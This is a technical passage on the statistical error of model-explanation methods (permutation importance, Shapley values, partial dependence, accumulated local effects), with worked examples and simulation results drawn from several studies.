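Molnar and colleagues' second theorem avoids this problem by using conditional permutation importance, which draws the new value of a feature from its distribution given the other features, so the altered rows look like real ones. Under this theorem, conditional importance is unbiased for its true value if the learner is unbiased and the loss is squared error.

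Their third theorem gives the exact gap between the true conditional importance and that of a fitted model, also for squared error:

$$PFI_f - PFI_{\hat f} = 2E_{X_C}\big[\text{Var}_{X_S|X_C}(f) - \text{Cov}_{X_S|X_C}(f, \hat f)\big].$$

Suppose the true function is $x_1$, with variance 1 and independent of the other features. Its importance is 2. A model that shrinks the effect to $0.8x_1$ has an importance of 1.6, and one that exaggerates it to $1.2x_1$ has an importance of 2.4. A fitted model can therefore exceed the true importance by overstating an effect, even though it cannot contain more information about the outcome than the true process does. The importance changes in proportion to $\hat f$, so for an unbiased learner the overstatements and understatements cancel on average. This is another way to see why the second theorem holds.

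The second theorem is hard to apply to real data because it needs the true conditional distribution of each feature, which the analyst has to estimate. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals ignore the error from this step. Ordinary permutation avoids this estimation but relies more on the assumption that the learner is unbiased, because permuted rows can lie far from any training data, where training has not corrected the model's errors. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives this as the reason that permutation importance can be highly misleading when features depend on each other.

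Model variance can also change which features appear important in real data. Molnar and colleagues fitted a random forest to measurements of 1,599 wines to predict quality. In a single forest, alcohol and sulphates had almost equal importance. Averaged over 15 refits, alcohol was clearly more important, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. In the heart-disease data, the two most important features were the same in the single forest and the average of 15: the slope of an electrocardiogram segment and the type of chest pain. The next feature was cholesterol in the single forest, close behind the top two, but the patient's sex in the average. Only the top two had intervals that excluded zero.

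### Errors in Shapley values

Computing a conditional Shapley value also requires an estimate of a conditional distribution. For each set $S$ of revealed features, the method needs the model's average prediction among rows with the same values of those features:

$$v(S) = E[\hat f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

A dataset may contain no other row with exactly those values, so every program has to approximate. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, split the resulting error. Let $v_N$ be the approximation based on $N$ rows, and $v_\infty$ what the same approximation would give with unlimited rows. Then

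$$\phi(v_N) - \phi(v) = \underbrace{\phi(v_N) - \phi(v_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{\phi(v_\infty) - \phi(v)}_{\text{structural bias}}.$$

Observation bias comes from having too few rows. In one of their examples, the model is $10x_2$ and the features are independent, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ should be 0. The dataset has 100 rows, and the row to explain, (5, 1), is the only one with $x_1 = 5$. The average prediction over rows with $x_1 = 5$ is therefore just this row's prediction, 10, when the correct average is 0. The features then seem equally informative, and each gets a Shapley value of 5.

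Structural bias comes from a false assumption. Suppose $x_1$ always equals $2x_2$, as with one price in two currencies. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then make identical predictions. For the row (2, 1), both predict 21, and since either feature determines the other, each should get 10.5. A program that treats the features as independent gives them 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second, no matter how many rows it uses.

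Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. To see the trade-off in numbers, let the fitted model be $\hat f = x_2$, with standard normal features correlated at 0.9, and estimate the average prediction among rows with $x_1 = 2$. The correct answer is 1.8. One approach is to average over all rows in which $x_1$ is close to 2. With 1,000 rows, the errors are:

| Rows included | Expected number | Systematic error | Typical random error |
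|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ within 0.1 of 2 | 11 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| $x_1$ within 0.5 of 2 | 61 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| All rows, as if independent | 1,000 | −1.80 | 0.03 |

Half of each error enters the Shapley value of $x_1$, and the same amount enters the Shapley value of $x_2$ with the opposite sign. The narrow window has the smallest mean squared error here. With only 100 rows, it would contain one row on average and be empty about a third of the time, so the wider window would be better.

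The methods that Zhao and colleagues review differ mainly in where they fall on this scale. Using only exact matches introduces no structural bias but requires enormous amounts of data. A surrogate, a second model trained to predict the first model's output from any subset of features, can err in either direction depending on how flexible it is. The version of TreeSHAP that follows the tree's branches replaces the condition $x_1 = 8$ with something like $x_1 < 10$, which introduces structural bias. Replacing the hidden features with one fixed reference row requires no data, so it has no observation bias, but its structural bias can be severe.

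They tested these methods on XGBoost models for hourly bike rentals and for income in census data. In the bike data, the actual temperature and the "feeling" temperature correlate at 0.99. TreeSHAP and the methods that rely on assumptions about the feature distribution gave much more importance to the actual temperature, while the surrogate gave the two similar importance. However, the surrogate needed far more rows. On the census data, most of the other methods had stabilised by 1,000 rows. With 10,000 rows, the surrogate's Shapley values still differed from those based on the full training set by much more than the other methods' values did.

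Even a large sample covered some feature values poorly. Zhao and colleagues added a pure noise feature that was near 0 in 99.9% of rows and near 10 in the rest. When they explained predictions for rows where it was near 10, the surrogate assigned the noise feature high importance.

Their terms do not match the usual meaning of bias. Observation bias is the error from one particular set of rows. Averaged over many sets, it contributes to estimation bias, and its spread around that average is estimation variance. Structural bias stays the same however many rows there are, as discretisation bias does, so it belongs entirely to estimation bias. Model bias and model variance do not appear at all, because Zhao and colleagues keep the fitted model fixed. To measure the error against the true function, one has to add the difference between the exact Shapley values of the fitted model and those of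 the true function:

$$\phi_{\text{computed}} - \phi_f = \text{observation bias} + \text{structural bias} + (\phi_{\hat f} - \phi_f).$$

Averaged over training runs, the last term is the model bias, and its variance is the model variance.

Whether a program has structural bias also depends on the estimand. The values 20 and 1 are wrong as conditional Shapley values but correct as interventional ones, which treat the features as independent by definition. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) judges each program against the version it is meant to compute. By that standard, the interventional version of TreeSHAP has no bias. A general method that averages over randomly chosen orders of revealing the features is also unbiased, but the random choice adds variance. More computing time reduces this part of the estimation variance, without additional data.

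Zhao and colleagues could not measure structural bias directly on real data, because the true conditional distribution is unknown. Instead, they assessed it indirectly by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones. The classifier flagged 54% of the rows that the independence assumption created from the bike data, and 45% of those from the census data. This rate indicates that a program relies on unrealistic rows, but it doesn't measure how far the Shapley values are wrong, since the model's predictions on those rows may still be sensible. In a simulation with normally distributed features, the conditional distributions have exact formulas, so the experimenter can compute $v(S)$ for a fitted model to any precision and separately measure both of the errors that Zhao and colleagues describe.

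## Choosing the rows on which an explanation is computed

An analyst with 1,250 rows can train a model on all of them and compute its partial dependence curve on the same rows, or train on 1,000 rows and compute the curve on the other 250. The first option gives her 25% more training data and five times as many rows for the explanation. The second makes the explanation sample independent of the model, so the curve has no estimation bias.

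### Reasons for each choice

Researchers usually hold rows out because a flexible learner fits some of the noise in its training outcomes. How much this distorts an explanation depends on what the explanation averages. Suppose the outcome is noise with variance 1, unrelated to any feature, and the learner predicts the outcome of the nearest training row. On the training rows the squared error is zero, because each row is its own nearest neighbour. Shuffling a feature gives most rows a different nearest neighbour, and the error rises to about 2, the variance of the difference between two independent outcomes. The permutation importance is therefore about 2 for a feature with no effect. On new rows the error is about 2 both before and after shuffling, so the importance is close to its true value of zero.

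With the same learner and the same training rows, partial dependence is right on average, because it averages predictions with their signs and the memorised noise has a mean of zero. A similar argument covers any learner that predicts with a weighted average of the training outcomes, provided the weights depend only on the features, as in an additive model with fixed smoothness. Over many training samples, the noise then adds nothing to the average curve, whichever rows the analyst uses. The argument holds only approximately for tree-growing programs, because they use the outcomes to choose their splits. Partial dependence also replaces the feature of interest in every row, so it evaluates the model mostly at points outside the training data.

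Some analysts prefer training rows because they provide a larger sample. Sample size matters most for accumulated local effects, where each average uses only the rows in one interval. With 100 intervals, 1,250 rows give an average of 12.5 rows per interval, and 250 rows give 2.5.

Cross-validation lets every row contribute to the explanation without explaining any model on rows it was trained on. The analyst splits the data into five parts, trains a model on four and computes its curve on the fifth. She repeats this until each part has served once as the explanation sample, then averages the five curves. However, the averaged curve describes the learner rather than any single fitted model, so it is less suitable for auditing a model already in use.

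### A comparison on simulated data

Heiß and colleagues compared these three strategies using the function with two correlated features, Friedman's function and the wave equation. For the tuned learners, they searched 200 settings on separate data. For the overfitted ones, they hand-picked settings that made them predict well on training data and poorly on new data. Their additive models could represent the product $x_1x_2$ because they included a smooth surface for every pair of features.

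With 1,250 rows from the correlated process, the mean squared errors for $x_1$, each against the true curve of the same method, were as follows:

| Curve and learner | Training rows | Validation rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, tuned additive model | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| PD, tuned XGBoost | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| ALE, tuned additive model | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
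| ALE, overfitted additive model | 0.0123 | 0.0277 | 0.0178 |
| ALE, tuned XGBoost | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

Training rows gave the lowest error in every line, and validation rows gave the highest. For partial dependence, the choice of learner mattered far more than the choice of rows. On training rows, tuned XGBoost had about 50 times the error of the tuned additive model, and nearly all of XGBoost's error was bias. Accumulated local effects had a much smaller error for tuned XGBoost because they avoid the rare feature combinations that partial dependence relies on.

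On validation rows, the overfitted XGBoost had a smaller bias for $x_1$ than the tuned version, 0.32 compared with 0.54. Its variance was larger, but its mean squared error was still lower, at about 0.19 compared with 0.30. For $x_2$ the order was reversed, with 0.39 for the overfitted version and 0.17 for the tuned one. Tuning a learner for prediction therefore does not guarantee a better curve for every feature.

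Heiß and colleagues found no consistent difference in the bias of partial dependence between the three strategies, even for overfitted models, but the variance did differ. For $x_2$, the partial dependence of overfitted XGBoost had a variance of 0.226 on training rows, 0.242 on validation rows and 0.129 with cross-validation. For tuned XGBoost, the variances were 0.014, 0.016 and 0.010. With 30 replicates, the standard error of each variance is about a quarter of its value, so a gap like the one between 0.014 and 0.016 is weak evidence by itself. Cross-validation gave the lowest variance for most learners and features, which is stronger evidence of a difference.

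### Why cross-validation helps overfitted models most

The nested design described earlier, with 30 new sets of rows for each fitted model, shows where the variance came from. For $x_1$ in Friedman's function, XGBoost's variance split as follows, with model variance first and estimation variance second:

| Curve and version | Training rows | Validation rows | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, tuned | 0.021 + 0.001 | 0.024 + 0.004 | 0.018 + 0.001 |
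| PD, overfitted | 0.083 + 0.003 | 0.097 + 0.015 | 0.043 + 0.003 |
| ALE, tuned | 0.023 + 0.011 | 0.020 + 0.074 | 0.015 + 0.015 |
| ALE, overfitted | 0.43 + 0.60 | 1.52 + 3.14 | 0.08 + 0.57 |

Most of the variance in partial dependence comes from the model. The validation curve came from one model trained on 1,000 rows, and cross-validation used five models trained on 1,000 rows each, so comparing the two strategies shows the effect of averaging over models. Cross-validation lowered the model variance by 56% for the overfitted model and by 24% for the tuned model.

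The formula given earlier for the average of several refits explains the difference. If the curves of two of the five models have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average, as a share of one model's variance, is

$$r + \frac{1-r}{5}.$$

The overfitted version's share of 0.44 implies a correlation of about 0.3, and the tuned version's share of 0.76 implies about 0.7. Any two of the five training sets have three quarters of their rows in common, so the tuned models' curves are similar and averaging them removes little of the error. Overfitted models fit the noise in individual rows, so replacing a quarter of the rows changes their curves much more, and averaging removes more of the error.

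### Why small validation sets hurt accumulated local effects

For overfitted XGBoost, accumulated local effects computed on the validation rows had a total variance of 4.66, or a standard deviation of about 2.2, while the true curve rises by only 7.2. Two thirds of the variance came from the explanation rows, compared with 13% for partial dependence with the same learner.

The main cause is the problem with jumps in tree models described earlier. Here one or two rows can determine the height of a large jump, and the error carries over to every later point on the curve. Chance differences in the number of rows per interval make this worse. The variance of an interval's average is inversely proportional to its number of rows, so intervals with only one row raise the typical variance more than well-filled ones lower it. With an average of 2.5 rows per interval, the typical variance of an interval's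 average is 0.5 times that of a single difference, compared with 0.4 times if every interval had exactly 2.5 rows.

Empty intervals also cause bias. The feature $x_5$ in Friedman's function is a simple test because its effect is linear, with slope 5 and no interactions. As calculated earlier, about 8.1% of 100 intervals are empty in a sample of 250 rows. If the program adds nothing for an empty interval, the average slope falls by 0.405. For a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1, this gives a typical error of $0.405/\sqrt{12} = 0.117$ along the centred curve. For the tuned additive model, the measured bias on the validation rows was 0.109, compared with 0.022 for partial dependence. Empty intervals therefore seem to account for most of the bias.

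Cross-validation doesn't solve this problem, because each of its five curves also uses only 250 rows. Averaging the curves reduces their scatter but not their bias, because all five are too flat by about the same amount. The results for tuned XGBoost on the correlated process fit this explanation, since the errors and variances imply a bias for $x_1$ of 0.09 on training rows, 0.15 on validation rows and 0.16 with cross-validation. An analyst who combines cross-validation with accumulated local effects should use fewer intervals, or place their boundaries so that each fold has rows in every interval.

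### How far the results can be trusted

Some estimates of the estimation variance were larger than those of the total variance, which is impossible for the true values. For one wave amplitude in the third process, Heiß and colleagues estimated an estimation variance of 2.36 and a total variance of 1.91 for overfitted XGBoost's accumulated local effects on validation rows.

The small number of replicates could explain that case, since the standard error of the total is about 0.5. It is less convincing for one of the features with no effect, where the estimation variance was 0.116 and the total 0.066, a gap of about three standard errors if the errors are normally distributed. They may not be, because an overfitted tree model can have a few very large jumps, which matter only when they fall in an interval with few rows. The estimate of the total uses 30 curves and can easily miss such rare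 events, while the estimation variance uses 900 and is more likely to include them.

The same problem affects the table for Friedman's function. Cross-validation appears to reduce the model variance of overfitted accumulated local effects by 94%, from 1.52 to 0.08, but averaging five uncorrelated or positively correlated curves cannot reduce the variance by more than 80%. The value of 1.52 is very imprecise because it comes from subtracting 3.14 from a total with a standard error of about 1.2.

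The strategies also differ in training sample size. The one that computes explanations on training rows trains each model on 1,250 rows, while the others use 1,000. The larger training sample could offset a small bias from reusing training rows, which would then go unnoticed. Computing each model's curve both on its own training rows and on a large fresh sample would isolate that bias.

The study covered only regression with little noise, few features and two types of learner. Heiß and colleagues acknowledge the low dimension and the small number of learners. They do not yet have a formal theory for explanations on training rows or for cross-validation, and they leave open what happens when the explanation rows come from a different population. They conclude that training rows are safe and often preferable for these two kinds of curve, and that cross-validation is a robust alternative when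 a model may be overfitted. This advice seems reasonable for data like theirs, but it does not extend to permutation importance, which depends directly on the outcomes.

### How many rows partial dependence needs

The correlated function, $f = x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, shows how the error depends on the number of rows. If the model has learned the function exactly, the centred curve computed from $n$ rows is $x_1(1 + \bar x_2)$, as before, and its variance is $x_1^2/n$. At $x_1 = 2$, where the true height is 2, the variance is $4/n$.

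| Explanation rows | Variance at $x_1 = 2$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 250 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 1,250 | 0.0032 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

All of this error comes from the interaction $x_1x_2$, which gives the rows different slopes.

An analyst with real data can use her own centred ICE curves to estimate how many rows she needs. If their variance at a point is $v$ and she wants a standard error of $s$, she needs $v/s^2$ rows. In the example, a standard error of 0.05 requires $4/0.05^2 = 1{,}600$ rows.

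Her answer depends on the interactions in the fitted model, which may be weaker or stronger than those in the true function. For $x_1$ in the correlated process, a perfect model would have an average estimation variance of about 0.0035 with 250 rows. Tuned XGBoost had only 0.0004, because the data contain too few unusual combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for it to learn the full interaction. Its curve is very stable across explanation samples but has the large bias described above.

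Overfitting can increase a feature's estimation variance because the model learns interactions that do not exist. In Friedman's function, $x_4$ does not interact with any feature, so its estimation variance should be zero. On the validation rows, it was 0.0006 for tuned XGBoost and 0.0150 for the overfitted version, which is as large as the variance for $x_1$, a feature that does interact.

Adding more rows also helps less once model variance dominates. For tuned XGBoost on Friedman's function, unlimited explanation rows would have reduced the variance of the validation curve for $x_1$ by only 14% with partial dependence, compared with 79% with accumulated local effects.

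Heiß and colleagues also measured the error from the rows alone by applying both methods to the true function instead of a fitted model. They used 50 sample sizes between 10 and 1,000,000, with 50 repetitions at each size. The error of partial dependence fell roughly as $1/n$ for $x_1$ in Friedman's function and was negligible at every sample size for $x_4$.

### How many rows accumulated local effects need

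In the same experiment, the error of accumulated local effects for $x_1$ was closer to $K/n$ in small samples and approached $1/n$ in larger ones, where $K$ is the number of intervals. For $x_4$, the error dropped sharply at about $n = K$ and then became negligible.

The correlated function shows why $K$ can disappear. Across an interval of width $w$ near $x_1 = z$, the prediction changes by $w(1 + x_2)$. Among the rows in that interval, $x_2$ has a variance of about 0.19, so the change has a variance of $0.19w^2$. The interval contains about $n\varphi(z)w$ rows, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Dividing by this number and adding up the narrow intervals between 0 and 2 gives

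$$\frac{0.19}{n}\int_0^2 \frac{dz}{\varphi(z)} \approx \frac{2.25}{n}.$$

The number of intervals cancels out if each contains enough rows. The corresponding variance for partial dependence between 0 and 2 is $4/n$, so accumulated local effects are slightly more precise here.

This result requires a smooth function. For a tree model, which has jumps, the error stays close to $K/n$. The favourable results for large samples therefore apply to the smooth true function and may be too optimistic for XGBoost.

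If 100 rows fall at random into 100 equally likely intervals, about 37 intervals will be empty. The average number of empty intervals falls below one with 500 rows and to 0.004 with 1,000. About ten rows per interval is therefore a reasonable minimum for avoiding bias from empty intervals, though tree models may need many more to keep the variance low. An analyst with only 250 held-out rows could use 20 intervals instead of 100. Programs can also choose intervals of different widths automatically, balancing the bias of wide intervals against the variance of narrow ones.

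### Background rows and explained rows for Shapley values

Computing Shapley values requires two sets of rows. The explained rows are those whose predictions the analyst wants to break down, and the background rows supply values for the unrevealed features. An interventional Shapley value is the average of the contributions computed against each background row separately, so the variance from the background falls as $1/B$ with $B$ rows.

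For the correlated function, the contribution of $x_1$ against a background row $(b_1, b_2)$ is

$$(x_1 - b_1)\left(1 + \frac{x_2 + b_2}{2}\right).$$

At the point (2, 2), the population average is 3.55 and the variance between background rows is 1.85. The standard error is 0.19 with 50 background rows, 0.14 with 100 and 0.04 with 1,000.

Unlike centred partial dependence, a Shapley value has this error even in a model without interactions. If the model is simply $x_1$, the Shapley value is $x_1 - \bar b_1$, where $\bar b_1$ is the mean of the background rows. With 50 rows, this mean typically differs from the population mean by 0.14. The error is the same for every explained row, so explaining more rows does not reduce it. In a plot of SHAP values against $x_1$, it shifts every point up or down by the same amount.

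Feature rankings usually rely on the mean absolute SHAP value, whose precision also depends on the number of explained rows. For the model $x_1$, a background error of 0.14 changes this mean by only about 1%, but the standard error of the mean is 7.6% with 100 explained rows and 2.4% with 1,000. If two independent features have true importances of 0.80 and 0.85, it takes about 1,240 explained rows for the difference to be twice its standard error.

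Experiments by Caraker and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues suggest that no single number of background rows works for every model and program. An analyst can check a given number by computing the values on several random backgrounds of that size. If the values vary little between backgrounds compared with the differences she wants to interpret, the background is large enough.

Training rows cause a further problem for tree ensembles, whose predictions can be noisier on these rows than on new ones. Suppose a random forest has fully grown trees and the outcome is pure noise with variance 1. Each training row is in the bootstrap sample of about 63.2% of the trees, and those trees return its own outcome. The forest's prediction for that row therefore contains about 63.2% of the row's noise, so its standard deviation is at least 0.63. For a new row, the trees return the outcomes of various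 neighbours, so more of the noise cancels. An even average over 20 neighbours, for example, would have a standard deviation of 0.22.

A row's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, so they are larger overall on the training rows, where predictions are further from the average, even though every true Shapley value is zero. Partial dependence keeps the signs, so this noise averages out, but it does not in a mean of absolute values. Features with many distinct values tend to receive more of the false importance because a tree can split on them in more places, which gives it more chances to fit noise. Loecher's 2022 work on debiasing SHAP values in tree ensembles addresses this kind of error.

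Using held-out rows reduces the error but does not remove it. In the example, the useless features have smaller SHAP values on new rows, but the values are still not zero because the forest uses those features in its predictions. Comparing SHAP values with outcomes on held-out rows can reveal that a feature is useless, because the two are then unrelated. The comparison fails on training rows, where high SHAP values go together with high outcomes because each prediction contains part of the row's own outcome. For a random forest, the analyst can make the comparison without setting aside any training data by explaining each row only with the trees whose bootstrap samples left it out.

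## How training sample size changes the recovered effects

More training data usually makes fitted models agree more closely with one another. Whether it also brings them closer to the truth depends on the learner's settings. Ridge regression shows this in a case simple enough to solve by hand. It fits a line but penalises large slopes, and for one standardised feature it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - b x_i)^2 + \lambda b^2.$$

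The solution is the ordinary least-squares slope multiplied by $n/(n+\lambda)$. If the true slope is 1 and the noise has variance 1, the least-squares slope averages 1 with variance $1/n$, so

$$\text{bias}^2 = \left(\frac{\lambda}{n+\lambda}\right)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{n}{(n+\lambda)^2}.$$

With a penalty of 50, this gives:

| Training rows | Average slope | Squared bias | Variance |
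|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 450 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| 4,950 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

Squared bias makes up 98% of the mean squared error with 50 rows and about a third with 4,950. Squared bias and variance are equal at $n = \lambda^2$, which is 2,500 rows here.

The bias shrinks because the penalty stays at 50 while the sum of squared errors grows with every row. Some programs instead add the penalty to the *average* squared error, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by $n$. If an analyst using such a program picks a setting equivalent to a penalty of 50 with 50 rows and keeps it as her dataset grows, her effective penalty always equals $n$. Her slope then averages 0.5, half the true effect, at any sample size. The variance still falls, as $1/(4n)$, so her estimates cluster more tightly around 0.5 as she adds rows.

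### Fixed settings and retuned settings

Flexible learners have many settings that act like this penalty. Take a single regression tree, a true function $f(x) = x$ with $x$ uniform between 0 and 1, and noise of variance 1. If the tree divides the range into $K$ equal leaves and predicts the average outcome in each, then averaged over the range

$$\text{bias}^2 = \frac{1}{12K^2}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{K}{n}.$$

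An analyst who limits the tree to three levels of splits gets at most eight leaves. Her squared bias stays at 0.0013 however many rows she adds, and from about 6,100 rows it exceeds the variance. If she fixes the number of rows per leaf at five instead, the leaves become narrower as the data grow. The bias then disappears, but the variance stays at 0.2. (A random forest reduces this variance by averaging many trees.)

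The error falls fastest if the number of leaves is the cube root of $n/6$, or 10 leaves for 6,000 rows and 20 for 48,000. Eight times as much data then cuts both the squared bias and the variance to a quarter. With a fixed number of leaves, the variance would fall to an eighth but the bias would stay the same.

Experimenters who vary the training sample size in a benchmark have to state whether they keep the learner's settings fixed or retune them at each size. Retuning shows what a careful analyst would get, but it changes the learner along with the data, whereas fixed settings show how one learner behaves.

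### How an effect spills over to a correlated feature

Now give the ridge regression a second feature, $x_2$, which has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of $\rho$ with $x_1$. The average slopes satisfy

$$b_1 + b_2 = \frac{n(1+\rho)}{n(1+\rho)+\lambda}, \qquad b_1 - b_2 = \frac{n(1-\rho)}{n(1-\rho)+\lambda}.$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and the same penalty of 50:

| Training rows | Slope of $x_1$ (true value 1) | Slope of $x_2$ (true value 0) |
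|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 450 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 4,950 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

With 450 rows, the sum of the slopes is close to 1, but the difference between them is less than half its true value. The two features rarely differ, so the data contain too little information about which one matters to outweigh the penalty. Although the slope of $x_1$ is 29% too low, the bias adds only 0.017 to the mean squared prediction error, which cannot fall below 1.

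Pichler and Hartig call this "causal spillover". In the simulation described at the start, it affected random forests, boosted trees and elastic net, but hardly affected the neural network, which had three hidden layers of 50 units and no regularisation. The data had five features, two with an effect of 1 and three with none, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even when all the features were independent, random forests understated the effects, and boosted trees and elastic net understated them less.

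The cause differs between learners. Elastic net includes a ridge penalty, so the calculation above largely applies. A random forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split. When the subset leaves out $x_1$, the tree can split on $x_2$ instead. More rows do not change how often $x_1$ is left out, but they allow deeper trees, which have more chances to split on $x_1$ later.

For boosting, Pichler and Hartig expected the opposite problem, in which the model attributes a weaker feature's effect to a stronger one. When they boosted linear models on two correlated features that both had effects, the first few models gave the stronger feature a slope of 1.5, which included the weaker feature's effect. Later models corrected this in small steps, and the final slopes were unbiased. Pichler and Hartig think the problem occurs in ordinary boosting mainly because it uses trees.

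A neural network also needs many training steps to separate the effects of correlated features. Both effects started near zero and reached their correct values only after far more steps than the network needed to predict reasonably well. The same happens when gradient descent fits a linear regression in small steps. If two features have correlation $\rho$, the error in the sum of their slopes shrinks at a rate proportional to $1+\rho$, and the error in the difference at a rate proportional to $1-\rho$. The difference therefore takes 19 times as many steps as the sum at a correlation of 0.9, and 199 times as many at 0.99. Analysts commonly stop training once the validation error stops improving, which may be too early to recover the effects.

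The network's good result also depended on training without regularisation. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, its biases were similar to those of random forests and elastic net. At a correlation of 0.99, even the unregularised network separated the two features less well than linear regression did with the same 1,000 rows.

Pichler and Hartig report the number of replicates in this simulation inconsistently. They give 500 in the figure caption, but 100 in one paragraph of the methods section and 500 in the next. For linear regression, the slope of $x_1$ should have a standard deviation of about 0.022 across replicates, so the Monte Carlo standard error of its bias would be 0.002 with 100 replicates and 0.001 with 500. Either number is enough to detect practically important biases, at least for learners about as stable as linear regression.

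They also tested whether the learners recover an interaction, using 200 replicates with 1,000 and 5,000 observations. Correlation between the interacting features increased the bias, and more observations reduced it. The neural network without dropout had the smallest bias among the learners that had to learn the interaction from the data.

### Few rows and many features

A second set of simulations by Pichler and Hartig had 100 features and 50, 100 or 600 observations. The feature of interest had an effect of 1, another had none, and the remaining 98 had effects spread evenly between 0 and 1. Correlations between features were weak on average and changed with every replicate. Each combination of learner and sample size had 1,000 replicates.

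All the machine-learning methods underestimated the true effect of 1, and more so with fewer observations. Neural networks and elastic net had the smallest biases, which also fell fastest as the sample grew, and random forests had the largest. For the feature with no effect, all the biases were small. Ordinary linear regression was unbiased with 600 observations, but 50 or 100 observations are too few to determine its 101 coefficients. Elastic net had an advantage because it assumes linear effects, and the true effects were linear.

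Before measuring these errors, Pichler and Hartig searched for good settings. They tried 1,000 random combinations for each learner with 20 replicates each, and recorded the error of the predictions and the error of the estimated effect. Then they used a random forest to predict which settings would minimise each error. The best settings for the two purposes were often quite different:

| Setting | Best for prediction (50, 100, 600 rows) | Best for the effect of $x_1$ (50, 100, 600 rows) |
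|---|---|---|
| Elastic net: penalty | 0.286, 0.028, 0.006 | 0.016, 0.018, 0.009 |
| Boosting: maximum tree depth | 2, 2, 2 | 11, 17, 3 |
| Boosting: learning rate | 0.07, 0.13, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.33, 0.39 |
| Neural network: hidden layers | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 2 |
| Random forest: share of features tried per split | 0.13, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.14, 0.93, 0.46 |

Ridge regression shows one reason for the difference. With independent features and more rows than features, the best penalty for estimating a single slope $\beta_j$ is $\sigma^2/\beta_j^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The best penalty for prediction is $\sigma^2$ divided by the average squared slope, because every slope contributes to the prediction error. If the slopes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average square is about 1/3, so the best penalty for prediction is about three times the best penalty for estimating a slope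 of 1. A learner tuned for prediction therefore shrinks the strongest effects too much, because the larger penalty also reduces noise in the many weak ones.

Correlation is another reason. Moving part of an effect to a correlated feature barely reduces accuracy, so tuning for prediction does little to prevent it. This would explain why the best forest for recovering the effect with 100 rows tried nearly all the features at each split. With 600 rows, however, the ranking of the settings was reversed. Individual entries in the table are imprecise, because each combination of settings had only 20 replicates and a fitted forest was then used to choose the best combination.

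Models tuned to recover the effect had lower errors in it on average, but Pichler and Hartig describe the difference as not large. They find this reassuring, because an analyst with real data can tune only for prediction. Tuning for prediction can still be much better than not tuning. Harun, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Exposure-Response Analysis*, simulated a clinical trial with 2,000 patients and used SHAP values from XGBoost to recover the effect of drug exposure. They scored predictions by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a good outcome above one without. On held-out patients, tuning raised this from 0.78 to 0.82, close to the best possible value of 0.84. The tuned model's SHAP values followed the true effect of exposure closely, but for another variable they were poor at both ends of its range. Because the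 study used only one simulated dataset, it cannot show how much of the error is bias and how much is variance.

The choice of features mattered more than tuning in Pichler and Hartig's work. In their simulated study of smoking, diet and lung cancer, lung volume was a collider, a variable that both the cause and the outcome affect. Models that included it predicted slightly better on new data from the same study, but worse in a simulated trial in which lung volume no longer varied with smoking, because including it had distorted the estimated effect of smoking. More rows of the original data would not remove this error, because the association between smoking and cancer among people with the same lung volume does differ from the effect of smoking.

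Their sample-size results also cover only linear effects, for which the average slope is the same wherever the rows lie. In a separate example, the true slope was 2 below a threshold and 0 above it, with most rows below. A neural network's average conditional effect was 1.95. When they gave more weight to sparse regions, it fell to 1.48, matching the slope of a straight-line regression. An experimenter who varies the sample size with a curved function has to keep the weighting the same, or the quantity being estimated will change too.

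### Eight times as much data

Heiß and colleagues ran their main simulation with 1,250 and 10,000 rows. The results below are for tuned XGBoost with explanations computed on held-out validation rows, which left 1,000 and 8,000 rows for training.

| Process, feature and curve | Bias: 1,250 rows | Bias: 10,000 rows | Variance: 1,250 rows | Variance: 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, $x_1$, PD | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.0123 | 0.0042 |
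| Correlated, $x_2$, PD | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.0155 | 0.0045 |
| Correlated, $x_1$, ALE | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0263 | 0.0025 |
| Friedman, $x_3$, PD | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.0209 | 0.0057 |
| Friedman, $x_5$, PD | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.0165 | 0.0046 |

When the training sample grew from 1,250 to 10,000 rows, the variance of the partial dependence estimate for $x_1$ in the correlated process fell to about a third of its earlier value, but the bias fell only from 0.54 to 0.42. Squared bias rose from 96% to 98% of the mean squared error. Accumulated local effects were much more accurate with the same models. Their mean squared error fell from 0.0471 to 0.0054, compared with a drop from 0.3008 to 0.1802 for partial dependence.

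With more training data, the bias of partial dependence on Friedman's function, where the features are independent, fell to between a quarter and about a third of its value at the smaller sample size, so XGBoost can make good use of the extra data. The correlated process has a different function as well as correlated features, but accumulated local effects had a much smaller error than partial dependence on the same models, which also points to the correlation as the source of partial dependence's error.

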